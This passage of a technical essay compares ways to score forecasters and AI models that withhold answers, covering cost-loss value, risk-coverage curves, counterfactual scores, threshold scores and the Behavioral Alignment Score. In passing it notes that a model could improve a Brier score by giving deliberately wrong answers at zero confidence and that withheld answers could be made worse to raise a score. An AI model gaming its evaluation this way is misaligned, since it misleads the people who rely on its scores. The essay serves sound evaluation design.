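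Misreading silence can cost even more. If the forecaster in the record withholds the 0.9 forecasts, the first builder loses nothing by falling back on the base rate, because the concrete is covered either way. But if the builder takes silence to mean that no rain is coming, the concrete is left uncovered on 30 days, 27 of them wet. Total expenses rise from $26,000 to $44,000, and the value falls from 0.27 to −0.93. An evaluator who assumes that users fall back on the base rate would miss this loss.

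The fallback may also cost money. The first builder loses $100 on each day with a withheld 0.1 forecast. If the builder bought an equally good forecast from someone else for $20 on each of those 40 days, the withheld forecasts would cost $800 instead of $4,000. A filled score that used the second forecaster's probabilities would show no loss, because it leaves out the $20 fee. The evaluator should count fees, delays and search time among the losses from withheld forecasts.

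A particular user's results over a limited period can also differ significantly from the expected value. *Exploring constraints on the realised value of a forecast-based climate service* (2019) therefore calculates the chance that a service will outperform a benchmark over such a period. For the first builder, the complete forecasts beat the base rate only if fewer than 12 of the 40 days with a forecast of 0.1 are wet. If the true chance of rain on such days is 20% and the days are independent, there is about a 9% chance that 12 or more will be wet. One disappointing season is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster should have withheld those forecasts.

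### False alarms and trust

The cost-loss model treats each day separately, but damage can build up over several days, and a user who has had several false alarms may ignore the next warning. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for both effects to relative economic value. It also lets C/L vary to reflect differences in vulnerability and the cost of prevention. The paper compares ECMWF's physics-based and data-driven forecasts for cities exposed to natural hazards, and finds that value is highly sensitive to the assumptions about compounding losses.

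Withholding some forecasts could be worthwhile if it keeps a user from losing trust in the others. In the record, the first builder covers the concrete on 60 days, 18 of which turn out dry, and 15 of those 18 false alarms follow forecasts of 0.5. Suppose the false alarms annoy the builder so much that after half of the days in each group, the builder stops using the forecasts and covers the concrete every day. The saving falls from $4,000 to about $2,000. If the forecaster had withheld the 0.5 forecasts, the builder would still have covered the concrete on those days, but would have blamed the forecaster for only three false alarms and might have kept the whole $4,000.

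This argument applies only to forecasts that add little to the fallback. Withholding the 0.1 forecasts to protect the builder's trust would lose the saving that the trust was supposed to preserve. The benefit also depends on how people react to false alarms, so an evaluator who gives credit for it needs evidence from users, such as how often they take precautions when a warning follows several false alarms.

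## Comparing systems that withhold different cases

An evaluator choosing between several systems may have only each system's score on the cases it answered. These scores don't allow a fair comparison if each system chose its own cases, because ordinary scores don't account for how hard the cases were. *An IRT forecasting model* gives the example of predicting games in a sports league. A given probability earns the same score whether the best team is playing the worst or two teams are evenly matched.

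Suppose three systems face the same 100 questions. System A declines the hard ones, B answers only the easy ones, and C answers everything. The table shows how many questions each system would get right, including those it declined.

| System | Easy (of 40) | Medium (of 30) | Hard (of 30) | Coverage | Answered-only accuracy | Accuracy if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 24 | 18 (withheld) | 70% | 86% | 78% |
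| B | 38 | 18 (withheld) | 6 (withheld) | 40% | 95% | 62% |
| C | 37 | 21 | 15 | 100% | 73% | 73% |

B has the highest answered-only accuracy, but would have the lowest accuracy if all three systems answered everything. An evaluator would not normally see the withheld answers, so could not calculate the last column for A or B.

### Scoring only the shared cases

The simplest remedy is to score only the cases that every system answered. Hurricane forecasters call this set a homogeneous sample. The method assumes that the shared cases are representative of the rest, which is most plausible when the missing answers are accidental.

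Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, describes a program that combines six hourly rainfall forecasts into one forecast for the whole period. Its gaps are accidental, because it returns nothing if any of the six is missing. Hamill excluded the incomplete cases and compared the program with a simpler method that adds up independent random draws from the same hourly forecasts. The program had higher Brier skill at all 12 lead times and for all three amounts of rain tested. For the smallest amount, 0.25 millimetres, the difference in skill grew from 0.029 six hours ahead to 0.063 at 72 hours.

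Both methods need the same inputs, so a missing hour affects them equally. The comparison is fair unless outages tend to coincide with weather that suits one method better than the other. But it doesn't measure how the gaps would affect a user. Hamill acknowledges that the program has no fallback and that a single missing hour would leave operational users without a six-hour forecast. A program that could work with five hours of data would get no credit for it, because the evaluator would have dropped the cases in which that ability mattered.

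If systems choose when to answer, the questions they all answer may be the easy ones. In the table, the only questions that all three systems answered are the 40 easy ones. B got 38 of these right, C got 37 and A got 36, which is the reverse of their order on all 100 questions.

Adding a system can also change how the others rank. Without B, A and C have 70 questions in common, and A leads by 60 correct answers to 58. Once B enters, only the easy questions count, and C leads A. A developer could exploit this by entering a system that answers only questions on which a rival is weak.

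Comparing systems only on the cases they all answered also becomes impractical as the number of systems grows. According to *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022), the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of epidemic forecasts, gathered predictions from more than 80 computational models. These included weekly case numbers for the United States, for states and for counties. If even one model had no forecast for a given county and week, that county and week would have to be left out of a comparison of all the models.

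Pairwise comparison keeps more of the data. For each pair of systems, the evaluator takes the cases that both answered and divides one system's average error by the other's. Each system's result is the geometric mean of its ratios against all the others, and lower is better. In the table, A makes twice as many errors as B on the easy questions and 10 errors to C's 12 on the easy and medium ones, so its result is √(2 × 10/12), or 1.29. B gets 0.58 and C gets 1.34. B still comes first because both of its comparisons use only easy questions. The method assumes that the ratio of two systems' errors would be about the same on the cases they didn't both answer.

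### Filling the gaps and adjusting for difficulty

An evaluator can compare the systems on all 100 questions by assuming a fallback for each withheld answer. Suppose that users search for any answer a system withholds, and that searching gives the right answer half of the time. Users of A then get 75 right answers, users of C get 73 and users of B get 68. If searching is right 90% of the time, users of B do best, with 92. Each ranking is correct for the users it describes, so the comparison is reliable only if the assumed fallback is realistic.

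Contests can also limit how many questions a forecaster may skip. Karger and colleagues originally required models to answer every question on ForecastBench. By August 2026, a model had to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data. Dominus reports that missing forecasts are replaced with 0.5, but also finds that the benchmark's "Imputed Forecaster" matches the market price on every resolved market question. This suggests that the benchmark still fills gaps on those questions with the crowd's forecast.

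Under the crowd rule, requiring models to answer at least 95% of questions limits the benefit of skipping but doesn't remove it. If a model's Brier score would be 0.3 worse than the crowd's on 5% of the questions, skipping them improves its average by 0.015. That is not much less than the 0.02 difference that *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reported on the benchmark between the best language model and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

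Contestants who answer every question they are asked may still have faced different questions, because they entered at different times. Bastani and colleagues explain that ForecastBench stopped ranking by plain Brier scores for this reason. It now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a question from a prediction market, that estimate is the market's Brier score. For a question generated from a dataset, a statistical model uses all the scores to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

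The superforecasters, for example, had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, while the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, and lower is better. Cassi, an AI system that answered different questions, scored −0.0220. Dominus reports simulations by the benchmark's operators that tested how closely the rankings produced by several scores matched forecasters' true ranking. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score, 0.64 for the plain Brier score, and 0.81 for the Peer Score, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses to compare forecasters on the same question.

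Forecasters may also choose when to answer, and a question often gets easier as its deadline approaches. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* allows for this by comparing each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts from other people. Someone who waits until the result is nearly certain is then compared with people who had similar information.

These adjustments assume that a forecaster's advantage over the reference is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this assumption on 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found it false. When the market's error was higher on a question, the average forecaster's error was higher by only about two thirds as much. The average forecaster also did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, and the adjusted score differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain prices. Forecasters free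 to skip questions could therefore improve their adjusted scores by skipping those with prices near 0% or 100%. An answered-only score instead rewards skipping the uncertain ones.

This effect was smaller among strong forecasters. For the 90 entries that beat the market or could not be distinguished from it, the variation was 0.013. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score by 0.0006, so the mix explains very little of their result.

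A lack of shared questions is a more serious problem. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, the best model in the 2025 report, came out in February 2025. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the two had no questions in common, so their relative performance is extrapolated through models that shared questions with each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same objection, though the company sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result.

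A published score may also change even if the forecasts stay the same. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench converts adjusted scores to an index from 0 to 100%, on which an uninformed guess gets 50%. The conversion uses the average difficulty of all the market questions, which rose between April and August 2026. In that period the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their adjusted score had not changed. An evaluator should compare index values only if they come from the same date.

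Adjusting for difficulty does not give separate reliability and resolution terms. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, extend Murphy's decomposition to contests with varied questions and unequal weights. Their method cannot directly handle forecasters who answered different questions, so they suggest filling in the missing forecasts first or using a statistical model instead.

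### Comparing error rates at equal coverage

If a system attaches a confidence to each answer, an evaluator can reduce its coverage to match another's. The evaluator ranks the answers by confidence, keeps the most confident ones until coverage is equal, and compares the error rates of the remaining answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and is right on 99% of those, and another that answers 80% and is right on 90% of those. The second model might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers, but an evaluator can't tell from the published figures.

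A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answered questions, called the risk, against coverage. For the three systems in the table, suppose that each is most confident about the easy questions and least confident about the hard ones. The curves then pass through these points:

| System | Risk at 40% coverage | Risk at 70% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
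| A | 10.0% | 14.3% | 22.0% | 0.133 |
| B | 5.0% | 20.0% | 38.0% | 0.152 |
| C | 7.5% | 17.1% | 27.0% | 0.138 |

B is the best choice for a user who needs answers to 40% of the questions and the worst for one who needs 70%. Because the curves cross, the evaluator has to know what coverage the user needs before choosing a system.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to study why some models trained to abstain have lower risk than models with a separate confidence filter. They split the risk at coverage c as

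risk = r/c − G − D(1 − c)/c,

where r is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. For A at 70% coverage, r is 0.22, G is zero because no training has changed the answers, and D is 12/30, which gives the 14.3% in the table.

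They applied this to TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions. They tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL withheld, the original model would have got an average of 84.3% wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a filter based on the probabilities that the original model assigned to its words, and 84.6% for one that asked the model the same question several times and checked whether the answers agreed in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk by about 5 percentage points.

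Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and added a filter afterwards. When the filter was a small classifier that used the model's internal states, average risk at equal coverage was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. The advantage was modest, and the combination did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

When two systems have different coverage, an evaluator can compare them at matched coverage only if at least one can be adjusted. A model that has learned to abstain typically gives just one point on the graph. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining moved its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. An evaluator can lower the coverage of a system that reports its confidence, but can't raise it without access to the withheld answers.

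Comparing systems at equal coverage also means treating all withheld questions as equally important. If two flood forecasters have the same coverage and error rate, the risk-coverage curve can't show that one withholds forecasts on ordinary days and the other withholds them before floods.

The area under the curve summarises the risk at every coverage level in one number, and a smaller area is better. In the table, A has the smallest area and B the largest, so a user who needed only 40% coverage and chose by area would pick A, which has twice B's error rate at that coverage. Much of the area may come from coverage levels that no user would choose.

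The area also gives very unequal weights to errors. An error enters the curve at the coverage u where the system first gives that answer, and it raises the risk at every higher coverage. Its weight in the area is therefore

∫ᵤ¹ dc/c = ln(1/u).

An error at u = 0.01, among the system's most confident answers, has a weight of 4.6. At u = 0.9 the weight is 0.11, so the first error counts about 44 times as much as the second. A heavy penalty for confident errors may be sensible, but the formula sets it regardless of how much harm they do. Because of this weighting, a few mistakes in the answer key can also have a large effect on the area.

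The area can also shrink when abstention gets worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy, the area fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and filter. In many of those 28, the filter had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the improvement in the answers outweighed this.

### What the system would have scored if made to answer

An evaluator may want to know how good the withheld answers would have been. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, define the counterfactual score as the expected score of a system if it had not been allowed to abstain. The last column of the first table gives this score for the three systems above. They suggest uses such as comparing paid image classifiers when the free versions decline some images, or checking what a car's software would do if it tried to hand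 over control to an inattentive driver.

Estimating this score without seeing the withheld answers requires two conditions. The first is that, for any given question, whether the system abstains is independent of whether its answer would have been right. Statisticians call this "missing at random". The system may still abstain more often on hard questions, as long as the difference depends only on the questions. Choe and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the test data are independent of the training data. It can fail if the system was trained on the correct answers to the test questions, because it could then use them to decide when to abstain.

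The second condition, positivity, requires the system to have some chance of answering every question. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier answers all 50 cases in one region correctly. In another region, it answers each of 50 cases with 20% probability and gets eight of its ten answers right. Each of those ten answers can stand for five cases, so the estimate for the second region is 40 right out of 50. The counterfactual accuracy is therefore 90%, compared with an answered-only accuracy of 97%.

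In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the probability of an answer from the data. Choe and colleagues combine such an estimate with a second model that predicts the score from the question. If m is the predicted score, s the actual score and a the estimated probability of an answer, an answered case contributes

m + (s − m)/a,

and a withheld case contributes m. The average over all cases is the estimate. Its bias depends on the product of the errors in the two models, so it can be small even if both are somewhat wrong.

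If a system always declines a certain kind of question, a is zero for those questions and no answered case can represent them. System A, for example, never answers hard questions. An evaluator who sees its 60 correct answers out of 70 knows only that its accuracy on all 100 questions would be between 60% and 90%. For B the range is 38% to 98%. C's 73% lies within both ranges, so the evaluator can't rank the systems from the visible answers. A fixed confidence threshold causes this problem whenever the same question always gets the same confidence.

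Choe and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with two classifiers that tended to abstain on borderline cases. The classifiers' counterfactual accuracies were 86% and 74%, while their answered-only accuracies were closer, at 86% and 81%. In 1,000 simulations with 2,000 cases each, the combined method's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference 5% of the time, as they should, when the models for the predicted scores and the weights were both flexible enough. With simple linear models, they missed it every time. Intervals based only on the predicted scores missed it in at least 64% of simulations, and intervals based only on the weights were about twice as wide as the combined method's.

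They also compared image classifiers on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard test set, where they could check the results against the withheld answers. When they used a single classifier with two random rules for abstaining, the interval for the difference in scores was −0.014 to 0.008, which correctly included zero. For two classifiers with a true difference of −0.029, the interval was −0.051 to −0.028.

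A third test violated the positivity condition by using one classifier with two fixed confidence thresholds. The interval, from −0.005 to 0.018, again included the correct value of zero. Choe and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the two versions abstained on similar pictures and had similar scores on the ones they withheld, so the result does not show that the method is safe for systems with fixed thresholds.

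Their remedy is to require vendors to reveal the withheld answer in an agreed fraction of abstentions, chosen at random. They argue that vendors can otherwise use abstention to limit their liability. As an example, they cite a US government investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which they say found 16 incidents in which the system handed control to the driver seconds before a crash.

### Should poor hidden answers count in a system's favour?

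The counterfactual score rewards a system for good answers that it withheld. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević proposed nearly the opposite in 2017. Their "classification quality" score, as Choe and colleagues describe it, gives credit for correct answers and for abstentions that withheld wrong ones, because a system that abstains only when necessary should have poor withheld answers.

Choe and colleagues show how the two scores can conflict. A second classifier, added to the example with two regions, abstains in the same way but is right on only 60% of cases in the second region, instead of 80%.

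| Classifier | Right answers given | Hidden answers right | Hidden answers wrong | Counterfactual score | Classification quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 of 60 | 32 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Second | 56 of 60 | 24 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The first classifier gives more right answers and has better hidden ones, but the second has the higher classification quality. A hidden answer earns a point under classification quality if it is wrong and under the other score if it is right, so the two scores add up to a fixed total for any set of visible answers. Classification quality is therefore a poor score for choosing between systems, because a developer could raise it by making the hidden answers worse, without changing anything users see.

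This scoring rule is more useful for deciding when a given system should abstain. If an answer has a probability q of being right, giving it scores q on average and withholding it scores 1 − q, so the best policy is to answer whenever q is above 0.5. That threshold suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not someone asking about a drug dose.

A system gets the same counterfactual score whether it withholds its worst answers, its best ones or none. The score suits an evaluator who may need the withheld answers later, but it doesn't measure whether the system was right to withhold them.

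Choe and colleagues suggest a variant of classification quality for when a human expert takes over the withheld cases. Each of these cases is given the expert's score minus the score of the hidden answer. This measures the gain from handing the case over, but it still rises if the hidden answer gets worse. A filled score counts only the expert's result for these cases, so it measures what the user receives from the system and the expert together.

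## When the event is the system's own correctness

When a language model states its confidence in an answer, the event it forecasts is that the answer is correct. That event depends on the model, whereas rain does not depend on the weather forecaster. Two forecasters who cover the same days therefore share a base rate, but two models that answer the same questions usually don't, because each model's base rate is its own accuracy.

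### A different base rate for every system

Suppose one model gets 10% of its answers right and always states a confidence of 0.1, while another gets 80% right and always states 0.8.

| Model | Accuracy | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Second | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first model has the better Brier score, though almost anyone would prefer the second. Both are perfectly reliable, and neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The difference in score comes entirely from the uncertainty term, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Unlike a weather forecaster, a model can lower this term by answering worse. If it gave only wrong answers, each with a confidence of 0, its Brier score would be a perfect 0. Using a skill score doesn't solve the problem, because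 each model has a skill of zero when measured against its own accuracy.

The Brier score can be used as usual when every confidence estimate refers to the same answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of estimating whether 1,784 trivia answers from one model were correct. The model's own judgement had a Brier score of 0.189 after calibration, while a copy of the model trained to judge answers scored 0.154. The uncertainty term was the same for both, so the improvement came entirely from better confidence estimates.

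Ravikumar points out that a model that answers only when confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone, and considers calibration figures strictly comparable only between models that answer the same share of questions. On one factual test that Ravikumar examines, eight models left between 0.9% and 75.3% of the questions unanswered.

A model can also look well calibrated just by giving confidences close to its average accuracy. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimated whether AI agents had completed their tasks. On software tasks, where the agents succeeded 73% of the time, one estimator mostly gave confidences close to that figure. The average gap between its confidence and the observed success rate was only 0.10, but the estimator was no better than chance at telling successes from failures.

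### Answering as a cost-loss decision

The cost-loss model can measure how much an answer helps the user, which these scores leave out. The user can rely on the AI system's answer or on a fallback. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and the fallback t. If the fallback is a search, for example, t could be the chance that the search finds the right answer.

If the model's answer has probability q of being correct, relying on it is worth q on average, so the model should answer when q is above t and abstain when it is below. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases in pattern recognition. The threshold t plays the same role as the cost-loss ratio for the builders deciding whether to cover their concrete.

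Compared with the fallback, a correct answer gains 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t, and an abstention changes nothing. Dividing by 1 − t, so that a correct answer counts as 1, gives the threshold score:

- 1 for a correct answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

The system's score is the average over all questions, including the ones it declined. The system loses 1 point for a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

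Users' actual gains and losses don't have to be on this scale. Ravikumar shows that any three rewards reduce to a single threshold, provided that a correct answer is worth more than silence and a wrong answer is worth no more than silence:

t = (value of silence − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a correct answer − value of a wrong answer).

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a command that would take 10 minutes to look up. A correct answer saves those 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 40. The threshold for answering is therefore 40/50, or 0.8, and a wrong answer loses 4 points if a correct one earns 1.

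Chow's rule doesn't require an exact estimate of q. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A model with poorly calibrated confidence can therefore still abstain well, as long as its estimates fall on the correct side of t.

Medical researchers use a score of the same form, called net benefit, to evaluate predictions of disease. In *Decision curve analysis*, a doctor treats patients whose predicted risk is at least t. Each treated patient who has the disease counts as 1, and each treated patient who doesn't counts as −t/(1 − t). *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to Peirce's measure of the usefulness of predictions, which is the profits from true positives minus the losses from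 false positives.

### Combining coverage and accuracy

Suppose a system gives R right answers and W wrong ones to N questions. Multiplying its threshold score by 1 − t gives its average gain over the fallback:

(1 − t) × threshold score

= [(1 − t)R − tW] / N

= [R − t(R + W)] / N

= coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t).

Moon and Terven et al. both use this identity. A system that never answers scores 0, and any other system scores above 0 only if its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds t. Answering one more question raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above t, even if it lowers accuracy on the answered questions.

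The earlier model gets 49 of the 50 easiest questions right and 31 of the other 50. For a user with threshold t, its gain is 0.80 − t if it answers everything and 0.5 × (0.98 − t) if it answers only the easiest half. These gains are equal at t = 0.62, which is the model's accuracy on the harder half. Withholding the harder answers therefore helps users with a threshold above 0.62 and hurts those with a lower one.

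The identity also shows which of the three systems compared earlier is best for each user. System C, which answers everything, is best for users with thresholds below 0.43. System A, which declines the hard questions, is best between 0.43 and 0.73. System B, which answers only the easy questions, is best between 0.73 and 0.95, where the upper limit is its accuracy on those questions. Above 0.95, the fallback is better than all three systems.

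In a real example, Terven and colleagues put two filters on the same model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions. Each filter released an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct was above t. The original filter used the model's own estimate, and the trained filter used the estimate from the copy trained to judge answers.

| t | Filter | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Gain over the fallback |
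|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Original | 40% | 77% | 0.048 |
| 0.65 | Trained | 41% | 84% | 0.077 |
| 0.85 | Original | 0.1% | 100% | 0.00015 |
| 0.85 | Trained | 21% | 89% | 0.0078 |

At the higher threshold, the original filter released only two answers, both correct. The trained filter made mistakes, but its gain was about 50 times as large. But on a second set of questions, only 54% of the answers the trained filter released at t = 0.65 were correct, so its gain was negative, meaning users would have done better with the fallback. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the filter on trivia, and their automatic grading also marked some correct answers as wrong.

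The Climate Prediction Center's all-area Heidke score turns out to be a threshold score too. It equals the issued-area score multiplied by coverage, or

100 × coverage × (accuracy on forecast squares − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3),

which is 100 times the threshold score at t = 1/3. At that threshold a wrong forecast costs half a point. The outlook for the winter of 2019–20, which scored 47.2, would score 16 at t = 0.75 and −59 at t = 0.9. The value of 1/3 comes from the number of categories on the map, not from what wrong forecasts cost the people who use it.

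### Averaging over users

A threshold score applies to users with one particular threshold t. If a model states a confidence c with each answer, each user can rely on the answer when c is above their own threshold. An evaluator can then average the score over users with different thresholds, as with the Brier score for rain.

Suppose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Users with t below c rely on the answer. If it is correct, their gains over the fallback add up to

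∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2 = ½[1 − (1 − c)²].

If it is wrong, their losses add up to

∫₀ᶜ t dt = c²/2.

Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both results are then contained in ½[y − (c − y)²], and averaging over all questions gives

average gain = (accuracy when always answering − Brier score) / 2.

The average gain is (0.10 − 0.09)/2, or 0.005, for the model that is right 10% of the time, and (0.80 − 0.16)/2, or 0.32, for the model that is right 80% of the time. With the accuracy term added, the more accurate model scores higher.

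It also removes the incentive to answer badly. If a model honestly states a confidence of q, its expected gain is q²/2, which rises with q, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Under the Brier score alone, where lower is better, the expected score is q(1 − q), so an answer that is certain to be wrong, with q = 0, gets the best possible score.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models with twice this quantity as the reward. They proved that a model cannot raise its expected reward by giving answers it knows are wrong. The proof also works for other bounded proper scores, but it fails for the logarithmic score. If that score replaced the Brier score in the reward, a model with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 from an honest attempt, but could get 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and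 stating a confidence of 0.

Their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, show that confidence can matter a lot when accuracy barely changes. The last column gives the formula's result for their figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
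| Trained on correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The untrained model was so overconfident that evenly spread users who relied on its stated confidence would have done better using the fallback. Training on confidence as well as correctness lowered accuracy by about one percentage point but raised the average gain by more than half.

A withheld answer adds nothing to the average gain, because every user relies on the fallback. The effect is the same as stating a confidence of 0. The base rate, which was the natural substitute for a missing weather forecast, doesn't work here because a user can't rely on an answer that the model never gave.

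If an answer has a stated confidence of c and a true probability q of being right, giving it adds cq − c²/2 to the score on average. This is positive when c is less than 2q, so withholding the answer raises the expected score only if the stated confidence is more than twice the true probability. For example, if a model's stated confidence is 0.9 on questions it gets right 40% of the time, each answer loses 0.045 on average. Withholding the answers would avoid that loss, but correcting the confidence to 0.4 would gain 0.08 per answer.

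### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, also average over users, but they average the threshold score itself, without multiplying it by 1 − t. A correct answer with confidence s then scores

∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s,

and a wrong one scores

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

The Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, is the average over all questions. Wu and colleagues prove that a model maximises its expected BAS by stating its true probability of being correct. The score also ranks the two models at the start of this section correctly, at 0.005 and 0.48. But it punishes confident errors far more severely than the average gain does:

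| Stated confidence | BAS if right | BAS if wrong | Average gain if right | Average gain if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.495 | −0.405 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 | 0.500 | −0.490 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | −8.21 | 0.500 | −0.500 |

The difference comes from the weight each score gives to users with high thresholds. When t is 0.99, a correct answer is worth only 0.01 more than the fallback, and a wrong one is worth 0.99 less. BAS multiplies both figures by 100, whereas it multiplies the corresponding figures for a user whose threshold is 0.5 by 2.

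Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object to this kind of average in medicine. Patients considering prostate cancer treatment may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects are. Patients who are more bothered by the side effects gain less from a treatment they need, but an average of net benefit counts the gain as equal for everyone. BAS similarly gives every user 1 point for a correct answer, even users whose fallback was nearly as good.

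The better weighting depends on how users differ. If some have better fallbacks than others, the average should include the factor of 1 − t. Suppose instead that every programmer needs 10 minutes to look up a command, but a wrong answer wastes 40 minutes for one and a whole day for another. A correct answer then saves both the same amount, as BAS assumes. Wu and colleagues let evaluators choose other weights, and a weight of 2(1 − t) gives accuracy minus the Brier score.

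They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, asking each for an answer and a confidence level together. These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results are more useful for judging the score than for judging current systems.

| Questions | Lowest BAS | Highest BAS |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −6.52 | 0.57 |
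| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | −3.86 | −0.48 |

All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, where the most accurate model was right only 33% of the time and all were heavily overconfident. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error, area under the risk-coverage curve and accuracy (19% and 20%) there. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

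Much of this damage was easy to repair. When Wu and colleagues asked Llama for three possible answers with a probability for each, and used the most probable one, its score rose to −0.25. Recalibrating its original confidences using 1,000 other questions raised the score to 0.02. Llama would have scored about the same by always giving its average accuracy, 19%, as its confidence. The recalibrated confidences therefore no longer misled users, but they did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

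### One certain error

BAS has no lower limit, because ln(1 − s) goes to minus infinity as s approaches 1. A single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 would make the average minus infinity, however good the other answers were. Wu and colleagues avoid this by capping confidence at 0.9999, which limits the loss from one wrong answer to 8.21 points.

The choice of cap can determine the result. Suppose a model gives ten answers with complete confidence and nine are right. Its BAS is 0.53 with a cap of 0.99, 0.08 with a cap of 0.9999, and −0.38 with a cap of 0.999999. Its average gain, to two decimal places, is 0.40 under all three caps.

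King and colleagues ran into this problem when they used BAS for AI agents. One of their methods asked a model ten times whether an agent had succeeded and used the share of "true" replies as the confidence, which is exactly 1 when all ten replies are "true". They report average scores of −13.72 and −13.87 for this method on two sets of tasks. They say they capped confidence at 0.9999, but with that cap no average could fall below −8.21, so the calculation must have used a cap closer to 1 or contained an error.

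A cap on confidence also involves an assumption about users' thresholds. If confidence never exceeds 0.9999, users with higher thresholds never rely on an answer, so they have no effect on the score. An evaluator should therefore base the cap on how high real users' thresholds go. A very high cap may be right for a system that controls dangerous equipment, where the average gain would be almost the same for a wrong answer at 0.99 as for one at 0.9999.

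Flores and colleagues recommend averaging only over the thresholds that users plausibly have. They compared four models that predict breast cancer, to be used in deciding who should take a preventive drug. Guidelines put the threshold for treatment between 1.66% and 3%. One model, tuned for a threshold of 2%, had the worst Brier score over the full range (0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for the others) but was the best of the four within the guidelines' range.

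### Long answers, partial answers and different fallbacks

These scores require each answer to be either right or wrong. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and if it counts as correct only when every claim is true, the probability that it is correct is hard to estimate. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. King and colleagues show that without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. That range includes 0.75, so it doesn't determine whether a model following Chow's rule with that threshold should answer.

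Their own method breaks the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims, estimates a probability for each and multiplies them. In a test on 495 agent runs, its average calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.35 for judging the whole task after seeing the same breakdown. Multiplying can therefore work well enough in practice, but nine true claims out of ten still count as a complete failure in the resulting score.

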